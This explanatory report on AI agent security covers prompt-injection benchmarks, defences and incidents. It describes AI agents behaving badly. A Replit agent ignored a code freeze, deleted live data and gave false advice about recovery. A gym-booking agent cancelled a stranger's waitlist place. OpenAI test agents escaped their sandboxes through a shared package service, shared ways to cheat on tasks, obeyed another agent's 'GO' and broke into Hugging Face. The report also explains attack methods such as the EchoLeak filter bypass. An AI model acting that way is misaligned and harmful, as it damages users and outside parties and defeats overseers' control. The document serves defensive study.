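A blank entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so the 21 agents with blank sandbox entries may still have sandboxes. The researchers used a different label when they could confirm that something did not exist. Developers may also show test results privately to large customers. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They did not test the agents themselves, and some developers have published more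 since, including Anthropic in its September 2026 system card.

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers generally said plenty about what their agents could do and much less about how they managed risks. The two editions chose agents by different rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute for one on the agent, because much of the risk comes from the tools, memory and permissions developers add. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four.

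Business products had the most gaps, with 66 per cent of their safety entries blank, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Developers of business products tend to publish certificates of compliance with general security standards. From these, the retailer can learn something about how a supplier protects customer data, but not how often the agent follows instructions in a hostile email. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test, a simulated attack on its systems, but does not publish the method or results.

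In HubSpot's commercial agents, too, the need for approval can depend on how the agent starts. An agent's actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can work in the background without it. If the retailer bought such an agent, it would need to test both a refund that an employee requests and one that a changed record triggers.

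## What controlled attacks show about defences

Dai and colleagues could see that an agent had a sandbox or an approval prompt, but not whether it would stop an attacker. Researchers can find out only by attacking an agent with the safeguard switched on and counting how often the attacks succeed. Several teams did this in 2026. Their results suggest that limits enforced by ordinary software hold up better than defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack, but these limits also stop agents from doing some of the work people want.

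### How a test works

Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates a bank, an office and other workplaces. In one of its tasks, a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. The tester chooses a goal for the attacker, such as a payment to a stranger, and places hostile content in something the agent will read during the task. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the stranger received money.

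Comparing runs with and without a defence shows how much the defence lowers the attack success rate. The tester also needs the completion rate, the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes, because an agent that refused everything would resist every attack.

An attack success rate of zero doesn't always mean that a defence worked. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In AgentDojo's simulated office, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly. In one run that the researchers examined, the agent read the hostile text in a calendar entry and went on answering the user's question. When the researchers directly asked the agent to carry out the six attack goals, it could complete only three.

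### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

A developer can adjust a filter until it catches every attack on a published list, but a real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by testing ten defences on five models, first with AgentDojo's standard attack and then with attacks that another model revised over six rounds. The attacking model received no information about which defence was in use, only how often each attempt had succeeded.

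These are some of their results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | What it does | Success of standard attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens what the agent reads | 0.0 per cent | 28.0 per cent |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to the user's task, with a model checking for conflicts | 2.6 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that screens what the agent reads | 7.2 per cent | 15.4 per cent |
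| DataFilter | Model that removes suspected instructions | 12.6 per cent | 33.4 per cent |

A buyer who saw only the standard results would choose PIGuard, which comes third of these four against the adaptive attack.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the gap was smaller on some other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of attacks on PIGuard rose from zero to 4.6 per cent. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence, so every defence looked nearly perfect. The gap could be quite different on a current model, but a fixed list would be an unreliable guide there too.

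Some of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from persistence alone. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, compared single, repeated and revised attempts in 96 scenarios. Repeating the attack raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and revising it added another 8.3. With so few scenarios, the true effect of revision could be anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 21-point rise.

Narisetty and colleagues also describe a larger study in which adaptive attackers broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

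### Training the model to resist

Model developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, as OpenAI does with attacks from its automated attacker. A company that rents the model gets this protection without doing any work, but it can't inspect the protection, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark shows how widely models differed in their resistance to attack in early 2026. It contains 215 scenarios in simulated versions of 24 business services, including Gmail and Salesforce. An attacking model writes a new attack for each run and has up to five tries. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded 32.1 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.4 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash, with the other six models in between.

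Dingeto and Leeney attribute much of the variation to training, pointing out that Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer as Sonnet, had a rate of 79.5 per cent. But they built the benchmark by trying 1,731 candidate scenarios on Haiku and keeping only some of those that at least partly worked. This inflates the rates in general, and probably Haiku's most, so the gap between the two Claude models may be smaller than it looks. Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI and Google models is better evidence, because the scenarios weren't selected using those models. The most resistant of them was GPT-5.4-nano, at 63.7 per cent, which suggests a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

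Newer models do much better in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a benchmark the company developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The attack success rate was 0.2 per cent after one try and 2.0 per cent after 15, compared with 5.5 per cent after 15 tries for the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

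TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injection succeeded against the GPT-5.6 models at average rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only 0.05 per cent of the time. This difference matters for the retailer because its assistant reads strangers' emails. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

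Developers now replace models so quickly that a system card can soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes them as two configurations of the company's latest and most capable model. Anthropic released their successors ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These are large improvements, but low success rates still matter when attacks take little effort. If Opus 5's 2.0 per cent rate held in real shops, a thief who made 15 attempts on each of 50 shops could expect to succeed at about one. How much the thief could steal would depend on what the assistant could do.

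### Guardrails that look for attacks

A guardrail can help protect a model that resists attacks poorly. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier to read each tool's result before the agent does. They replayed attacks in scenarios where the agent had failed without protection. On Haiku 4.5, the classifier cut the attacks' success rate from 87.1 to 11.0 per cent, and the reductions on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were similar. The classifier took about 39 milliseconds to check a result on an ordinary processor.

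The test used the same attacks with and without the classifier, so the attacker had no chance to adapt them to it. PIGuard's results suggest that the remaining 11 per cent could rise considerably if the attacker adapted. The classifier was also less reliable against unfamiliar attackers. It caught 99.2 per cent of attacks on services it had not seen in training, but 85.5 per cent of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, whose attacks it had not seen either. Both researchers work for the software company StackOne Technologies and were testing their own guardrail.

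Existing guardrails did far worse on Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark. ProtectAI's classifier detected 9.8 per cent of the attacks, and Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected none. Yet the ProtectAI classifier had stopped most of AgentDojo's standard attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests. Dingeto and Leeney use subtler attacks, and they point out that developers trained most existing guardrails on chat messages rather than tool results.

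Guardrails make an agent less useful when they remove harmless text. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model, even when there was no attack. At the retailer, such a filter might delete a customer's explanation of what is wrong with the kettle because "please send the refund to my card" looks like an instruction.

Dingeto and Leeney's classifier raised no false alarms on 110 harmless tool results from simulated runs, but a test of this size can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 2.7 per cent. At that rate, if the retailer's assistant read 100,000 emails and records a day, the classifier would wrongly block 2,700 of them.

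### Keeping secrets in a chatbot

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that kept trying for far longer. They put three made-up credentials in a chatbot's system prompt, and an automated attacker tried to extract them by talking to the chatbot. The attacker sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, and the study used more than 20,000 attacks in total. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

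With no defence, the chatbot revealed everything almost at once. Five defences relied at least partly on a model's judgement, and all five eventually allowed what the researchers class as a critical leak. Screening incoming messages failed after 39 rounds, and adding security rules to the system prompt failed after 49. The longest-lasting of the five, which repeated the rules at the start and end of the prompt, held for 277 rounds. None of the five failed completely in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would not have shown how weak they were.

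The defence that held was a fixed rule in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

This result covers only leaks of exact text from the system prompt, because both the filter and the program that scores the leaks search for exact matches. If the chatbot had disclosed a credential in an altered form, both could have missed it.

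The other defences also worked better together than their separate failures suggest. When the researchers removed only the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the scores were too low for any to have revealed a complete credential.

Employees of Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, wrote the study with a University of Michigan researcher. The study recommends verifying defences with tools like the company's own. It tested only whether a chatbot leaks secrets, and the chatbot had no tools to misuse. The retailer can reasonably conclude that it shouldn't put passwords in a system prompt. But a filter that checks replies for known text would not detect a fraudulent refund, and it couldn't determine whether an address in a reply belonged to the customer asking.

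### Limits enforced outside the model

Progent, an open-source defence, checks every tool call against rules about which tools and inputs the task needs. A model writes the rules and can update them during the task, but ordinary software applies them. An attacker who fools the agent still has to get a forbidden action past that software.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They averaged the results over three simulated workplaces and three complete runs.

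| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8 per cent | 45.2 per cent |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2 per cent | 27.1 per cent |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6 per cent | 25.8 per cent |

The adaptive attack, which targeted the model that writes the rules, did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers think their changes also made the agent less likely to obey, and they acknowledge that the low figure may therefore partly reflect a weak attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools on the same principle.

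Ma and colleagues' test with a stronger attacker provides better evidence. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time with no defence and 7.7 per cent with Progent. Neither team tested an attacker who tried to do harm using only actions the rules allow.

Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests, but by about 18 in Narisetty and colleagues'. One team measured completion without attacks and the other during them, which may explain part of the difference. A small model also probably writes poor rules that block legitimate steps. Progent did not reduce completion in the simulated bank, but in the workplace chat system completion fell from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent. Agents using Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

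Stricter systems can reduce task completion more. CaMeL has a model write a short program for each task, and it tracks where every piece of data came from. It was the most effective defence overall in Ma and colleagues' study, but it also reduced completion the most on four of the five models. CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller drop, from 84 to 77 per cent, using OpenAI's more capable o3 model. DRIFT lowered completion on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent. ROPE, which Ma and several of the same colleagues designed, also tracks the origin of data, and it lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points.

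Limiting the actions an AI application can take does little to stop it from producing false or misleading text. An attacker who can't make the retailer's assistant issue a refund may still be able to make it falsely tell a customer that a parcel is lost.

### One design pattern at the retailer

The retailer can also build restrictions into the assistant from the start. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that untrusted text should not be able to trigger any harmful action after an agent reads it. They describe six designs with this goal, including plan-then-execute, in which the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside.

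Suppose a logged-in customer asks where a parcel is and mentions having emailed about it. The model reads only this message and writes a plan with three steps: look up the customer's order, search the mailbox for related emails, and reply in the chat. The harness saves the plan and will run only those three steps.

The mailbox search then returns the hostile email with its hidden refund request. Even if the email fools the model into writing a tool call for a refund, the harness rejects the call because the plan contains no refund. For the same reason, the email can't make the assistant change a delivery address or send a request to the billing agent. Rewriting the email doesn't help the attacker, because the harness doesn't use the email's text to decide which calls to allow.

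The email can still affect the content of an approved step. It might make the reply wrong or add a link that leaks the customer's address. The retailer therefore has to remove outside links from replies and take order numbers and payment details from its own records. It also has to limit the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders.

| Customer's request | Can the assistant still do it? | What could a hostile email still do? |
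|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Yes | Make the answer wrong |
| "Refund the kettle I returned" | Yes, to the original card | Make the confirmation message wrong |
| "Send it to the new address in my email" | Only if the customer types the address into the chat | Redirect the parcel, if the assistant took the address from an email |
| "Sort out the complaint I emailed" | No, an employee has to take over | Mislead the employee |

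The last request is the most serious loss because the assistant can't plan a response without reading the email, which might call for a refund, a replacement or an apology. The retailer could put every possible action in the plan, but then the hostile email could trigger any of them.

The assistant also becomes less able to handle surprises. If the order lookup shows that the courier returned the parcel to the warehouse, an unrestricted agent could arrange a new delivery immediately. With a fixed plan, the assistant has to tell the customer, wait for an answer and write a new plan. Many customers would accept one more message, but the retailer bought the agent partly to avoid these exchanges.

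Another of the six patterns can recover some of this by having a second model, which has no tools, read the untrusted text. The retailer could let that model return only one of four labels for a complaint: late, damaged, wrong item or other. Ordinary software would then choose an action for the customer's own order. At worst, a hostile email could cause the wrong label, so the customer might receive a replacement instead of a refund. Unusual complaints would still go to an employee.

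Neither pattern stops a dishonest customer, because the plan comes from the customer's own message. The retailer still needs its $50 refund limit and a check that the kettle came back.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot, but they assume that it reads only the company's own information, so their main concern is what customers type. One suggestion is to accept only requests similar to those on an approved list. This is safer than letting the model handle any request, but it turns away customers whose requests the developers didn't anticipate.

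### Vague requests are the hardest to protect

The complaint that the planned assistant can't handle belongs to a type of task that is risky under most defences. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests specify the action and every detail. Others name the action, such as paying a bill, but leave the amount and payee to a file. The vaguest requests leave even the action open, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

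With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on the vaguest tasks, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent on the other two groups. The difference remained with filters in place. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 54.2 per cent of the vaguest tasks and 17.3 per cent of the fully specified ones. When a user has asked the agent to follow whatever a document says, hostile text can look like a normal part of the task, so a filter has little to detect.

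Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11 per cent in all three groups. For many of the vaguest tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information. That blocks the attacker, but it also stops the agent from changing anything even when the to-do list is genuine.

Dingeto and Leeney found a similar effect. Two of their five types of attack succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on any model because the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only one field. The retailer could apply this by showing customers their recent orders with buttons for a refund, a replacement or a new address. A customer who presses "refund" next to the kettle has specified both the action and the order.

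Having the agent ask clarifying questions may be a poor substitute. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents became much more susceptible to injection while clarifying an ambiguous request.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

These studies and system cards all report attack success rates, so it is tempting to put the numbers in one list.

| Attack success | What the testers attacked | How they attacked it |
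|---|---|---|
| 1.75 per cent | An agent behind two Meta guardrails | The public AgentDojo benchmark |
| 2.0 per cent | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 tries in 28 scenarios |
| 3.77 per cent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average over OpenAI's tests of indirect injection |
| 4.2 per cent | Qwen2.5-7B with Progent | AgentDojo's standard attack |
| 32.1 per cent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a guardrail | Up to five tries in scenarios selected because they had worked on Haiku 4.5 |

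The order of the rows gives almost no indication of which system is safest. The Meta figure comes from VentureBeat, which compared disclosures from four developers and found that the developers test different things. Meta's two guardrails cut attack success from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent, but one of them, PromptGuard 2, detected none of Dingeto and Leeney's attacks. The agent in Meta's test had a low attack success rate even without protection, while Dingeto and Leeney used scenarios in which attacks had already worked.

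An attack's success rate against a single model can vary widely with the setting and safeguards, so a developer and a competitor could truthfully quote very different figures. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface reached a success rate of 78.6 per cent within 200 tries, which added safeguards lowered to 57.1 per cent. The same attack failed every time in a restricted coding environment.

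Studies also define a successful attack differently. Dingeto and Leeney count attacks that only partly worked as successes, whereas AgentDojo checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Deep and colleagues count a revealed fragment of a system prompt as a leak, though it might not harm the retailer.

Sometimes the attackers differ even within one study. Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three credentials within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was better at defending or worse at attacking.

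Comparisons are more reliable when only one thing changes, as in Anthropic's runs of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same benchmark. To choose between two models, the retailer should test each one in its own assistant, give the attacker the same goals and number of tries, and count how many legitimate refunds each version completes.

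## What incidents reveal about practice

Incidents show what happens in systems that people actually use, including mistakes that nobody thought to simulate in controlled attacks. The five cases here became public between June 2025 and August 2026 and range from a retrieval assistant to hundreds of agents working together. Two caused no known harm.

| Case | Kind of system | Known harm | Who noticed first |
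|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Retrieval assistant | None | Outside researchers |
| Amazon Q coding extension | Coding agent | None, because the attacker's code did not run | Outside researchers |
| Replit database deletion | Coding agent | The agent deleted live data, which the user later recovered | The user |
| Gym booking in Australia | Personal agent | A stranger lost a place on a waitlist | The user |
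| Break-in at Hugging Face | Many agents in a test | The agents took private code and credentials from another company | Hugging Face |

### A demonstrated flaw and a near miss

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could steal some of this data by sending an employee a single email, even if the employee clicked nothing. The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, exposed any data in the assistant's input, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

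*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attack sent by email got past several safeguards in turn. The email's instructions were subtle enough to pass a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch them. A filter for outside links missed one way of writing a link. The browser then loaded an image automatically, and a rule that should have blocked the request allowed it because it went through an approved Microsoft Teams address. Anthropic's Cowork had a similar problem in which an attacker could take files out through an approved address.

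Copilot's permission rules did not help, probably because the employee was allowed to see the data that Copilot would have passed to the stranger. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the Aim Labs researchers argue that an outsider's email should not be able to affect privileged data at all. Their position is close to the rule David C passed on, which reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

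Microsoft finished the patch in May, about four months after the report, and customers did not have to install anything. The company said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The attack followed a known pattern. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, noted that researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products. Microsoft had evidently prepared for the usual version of the attack, so a regression test with an ordinary link would probably have passed. A test that tried many link formats and checked whether any private data left the system would have had a better chance of catching the leak. Monitoring network traffic for unfamiliar destinations might have missed it, because the request used one of Microsoft's own addresses.

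Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can install as an extension to their editor. In July 2025, AWS announced that an attacker had added malicious code to the extension's public repository. AWS's build system then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with inappropriately broad permissions.

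AWS revoked the token, removed the malicious code and released a new version. Its controls had failed to keep the code out of a release that reached customers, but the attacker had made a syntax error that prevented the code from running and causing harm.

Testing the assistant's behaviour might not have revealed the problem, because code that never runs doesn't change behaviour. A token with narrower permissions would have been more useful, as would requiring a second person to approve every change before release. AWS could also have compared each release's contents with the list of approved changes. Its bulletin doesn't state how long version 1.84.0 was available before outside researchers reported the problem.

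A test for this fault would not have protected the product from others. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that opening a malicious project could make software behind the same assistant run commands from the project's settings, once the user had agreed to trust the project. That attack doesn't need access to AWS's repository.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

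In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-English requests, deleted a live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, but the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. The app also used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so an agent experimenting with half-finished code could delete real records.

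The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack reported that Replit's documentation already described a way to restore earlier versions. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also says that the agent had no access to the documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin considered both the possibility that the agent made up the claim and the possibility that it didn't know about the restore option. In either case, a company needs a recovery procedure that doesn't depend on the agent's advice.

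Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded two days later. Masad promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, made it easier to restore old versions and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now runs the two kinds of database on different infrastructure. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that the planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze.

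A simple regression test would have exposed the main fault. A tester could use the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy record from the live database, and the test would pass only if the database blocked the deletion. The test doesn't involve a model, so one run is enough. A monitor that reported the real deletion afterwards would have added little, because Lemkin found out anyway.

The gym case involved a service that belonged to someone else. An Australian man, whom news reports call Andrew, used an agent to book fitness classes. He ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled the place of the first person on a waitlist where Andrew was fourth.

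The gym's booking software checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding someone to a waitlist, but it did not check whether a place belonged to the person cancelling it. When Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation of a stranger's place, the identity checks prevented it from putting the stranger back.

Andrew learned what had happened from the agent's message. At his request, the agent drafted an email reporting the flaw to the booking software's supplier, and he approved the email. The supplier told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so it is unclear whether it fixed the flaw. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place.

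The software company could have caught this by having one test account try to cancel another's booking. A rule that flagged cancellations by anyone other than the booking's owner would also have caught it. Andrew could have required the agent to ask him before taking any action that affected another customer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends this kind of human review in its notice on the case and warns online services that agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale.

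### Warnings that did not stop the tests at OpenAI

The most serious of the five cases began as a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

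Each agent ran in a sandbox without direct internet access and was supposed to work alone. But the agents needed software packages, so all the sandboxes could reach a shared package service called Artifactory, which had internet access. Many sandboxes used the same login for it. OpenAI reports that agents used the service to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to get online. A retailer could have the same weakness if it put its billing and delivery agents in separate sandboxes but let both write to one ticketing system.

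OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | Leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitor flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
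| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff took the service offline, removed the shared login and blocked known routes, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitor flagged unusual use of Artifactory accounts | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

Repairs in early July blocked the routes that staff knew about. Three early attempts to get online through the rebuilt service failed, but by 8 July an agent had found another way online. A regression test for the old routes would have passed. OpenAI now recommends using AI red-team agents to check continuously that the security rule itself holds, in this case that no sandbox can reach the internet by any path.

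Communication between the agents made the attack much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

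Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up and instead shared ways to cheat.

The agents also accepted one another's authority too easily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and continued. For this reason, the six agencies want a central service to check each delegated request. Some agents refused to take part, but the others could carry on without them.

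Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, still unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

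OpenAI already used monitors that read models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this behaviour by studying the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The monitoring it had in June detected the network scanning, but staff let the test continue.

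The most useful change may therefore be OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting out who must respond to misbehaving models and who can stop a test. The retailer could adopt the same default for its refund agent, since pausing refunds for an hour would do little harm.

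OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the test environment and began isolating risky tests more strictly. It required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It stopped training and running the research model on 25 July. A month later, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

### Ordinary errors and a model's choices

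Familiar security failures played a part in all five cases, while the model's part varied.

| Case | Ordinary failure | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A filter missed a link format, and an approved address let data out | It could be led to follow a stranger's instructions |
| Amazon Q | A token had too much access, and nothing stopped the release | Nothing, since the code did not run |
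| Replit | One database held both development and live data | It ignored the freeze and gave false advice about recovery |
| Gym booking | The software did not check who owned a booking | It cancelled a stranger's place |
| Hugging Face | Agents shared a login and a route to the internet, and staff did not act on warnings | It found new flaws, cooperated with other agents and attacked an outside company |

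RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, argues that the workflow around a model is usually the weak point. Excessive permissions and missing approval steps remain even if a company switches to a better model. The cases strongly support this. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data from any agent or careless programmer. Amazon Q's token would have been just as dangerous in an extension with no AI. Even at Hugging Face, the agents relied partly on credentials that people had left exposed online.

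This explanation doesn't account for why the weaknesses led to harm when they did. A gym customer using the normal booking page would be unlikely to discover that they could cancel other people's places, and most who did wouldn't cancel them. A contractor who had received eleven warnings not to change anything would probably have stopped. Companies often leave permissions loose because they trust employees not to abuse them, and an agent may not show the same restraint.

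OpenAI's later experiments provide more direct evidence that behaviour matters. When the company added the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise systems in this test fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. But a lower rate can still be too high when many agents are running. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent could share a stolen credential with all the others.

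People disagreed about the gym case along similar lines. The Next Web reports that the security researcher Florian Roth blamed the request, because Andrew had asked to move up the waitlist when the gym offered no legitimate way to do it. A writer at Engadget asked whether users are now supposed to tell an agent not to hack anything when they request a gym class. TechRadar's Graham Barlow thought the gym's software should have been harder to break. The Australian Signals Directorate treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

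Legal responsibility is also unclear. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that the candidates include the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system.

A security team should address the ordinary failures first, because it can fix them itself and the fixes protect against people as well as agents. The retailer can't retrain Claude, but it can check who owns an order before cancelling it. It should also expect agents to find such gaps, as NIST, NSA and CISA advise, even where no employee has.

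### Why incidents are a poor guide to risk

The first public account of an incident is often incomplete. In its original bulletin, dated 23 July 2025, AWS said only that someone had attempted an unapproved change and that it had not affected users. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. A customer who read only the first version could reasonably have thought that the code never left AWS.

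Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's first account did not name Artifactory and that OpenAI's first account described the models only vaguely. OpenAI later published far more than most companies do after an incident, and it let METR's team read more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. METR also acknowledges that, when drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

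The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response were outside METR's scope, so the account of the missed warnings in May, June and July comes from OpenAI alone.

Like OWASP's incident data, these cases leave out systems that ran without trouble, and nobody has a reliable count of the agents in use. Controlled tests do record the number of attempts. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. However, a rate from tests may not apply to agents doing ordinary work.

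Lists of incidents can mix real harm with demonstrations, which makes real harm harder to count. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 36 "prominent studies and real-world incidents" to show that attacks on LLM applications have become more elaborate. This is useful for learning what attackers could do. But a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers reported before any known theft, isn't evidence of how often thefts happen, and a list may grow partly because there are more researchers. The paper also gives two different counts of attacks that passed through at least four stages, at least 21 in one place and at least 15 in another.

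Sources can describe the cause of the same incident differently. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to use and misuse of the system, while the Australian Signals Directorate described unintended behaviour by the agent. Someone counting incidents by cause could therefore put this one in either group.

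The order of events in the gym case is also uncertain. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent removed the stranger after Andrew asked to move up the list. The Next Web reports that it had already done so as a test. The cancellation was an extreme way of carrying out a request in the first version, but nobody had asked for it in the second. The main public evidence is the agent's messages, and an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong, as Replit's was about recovery.

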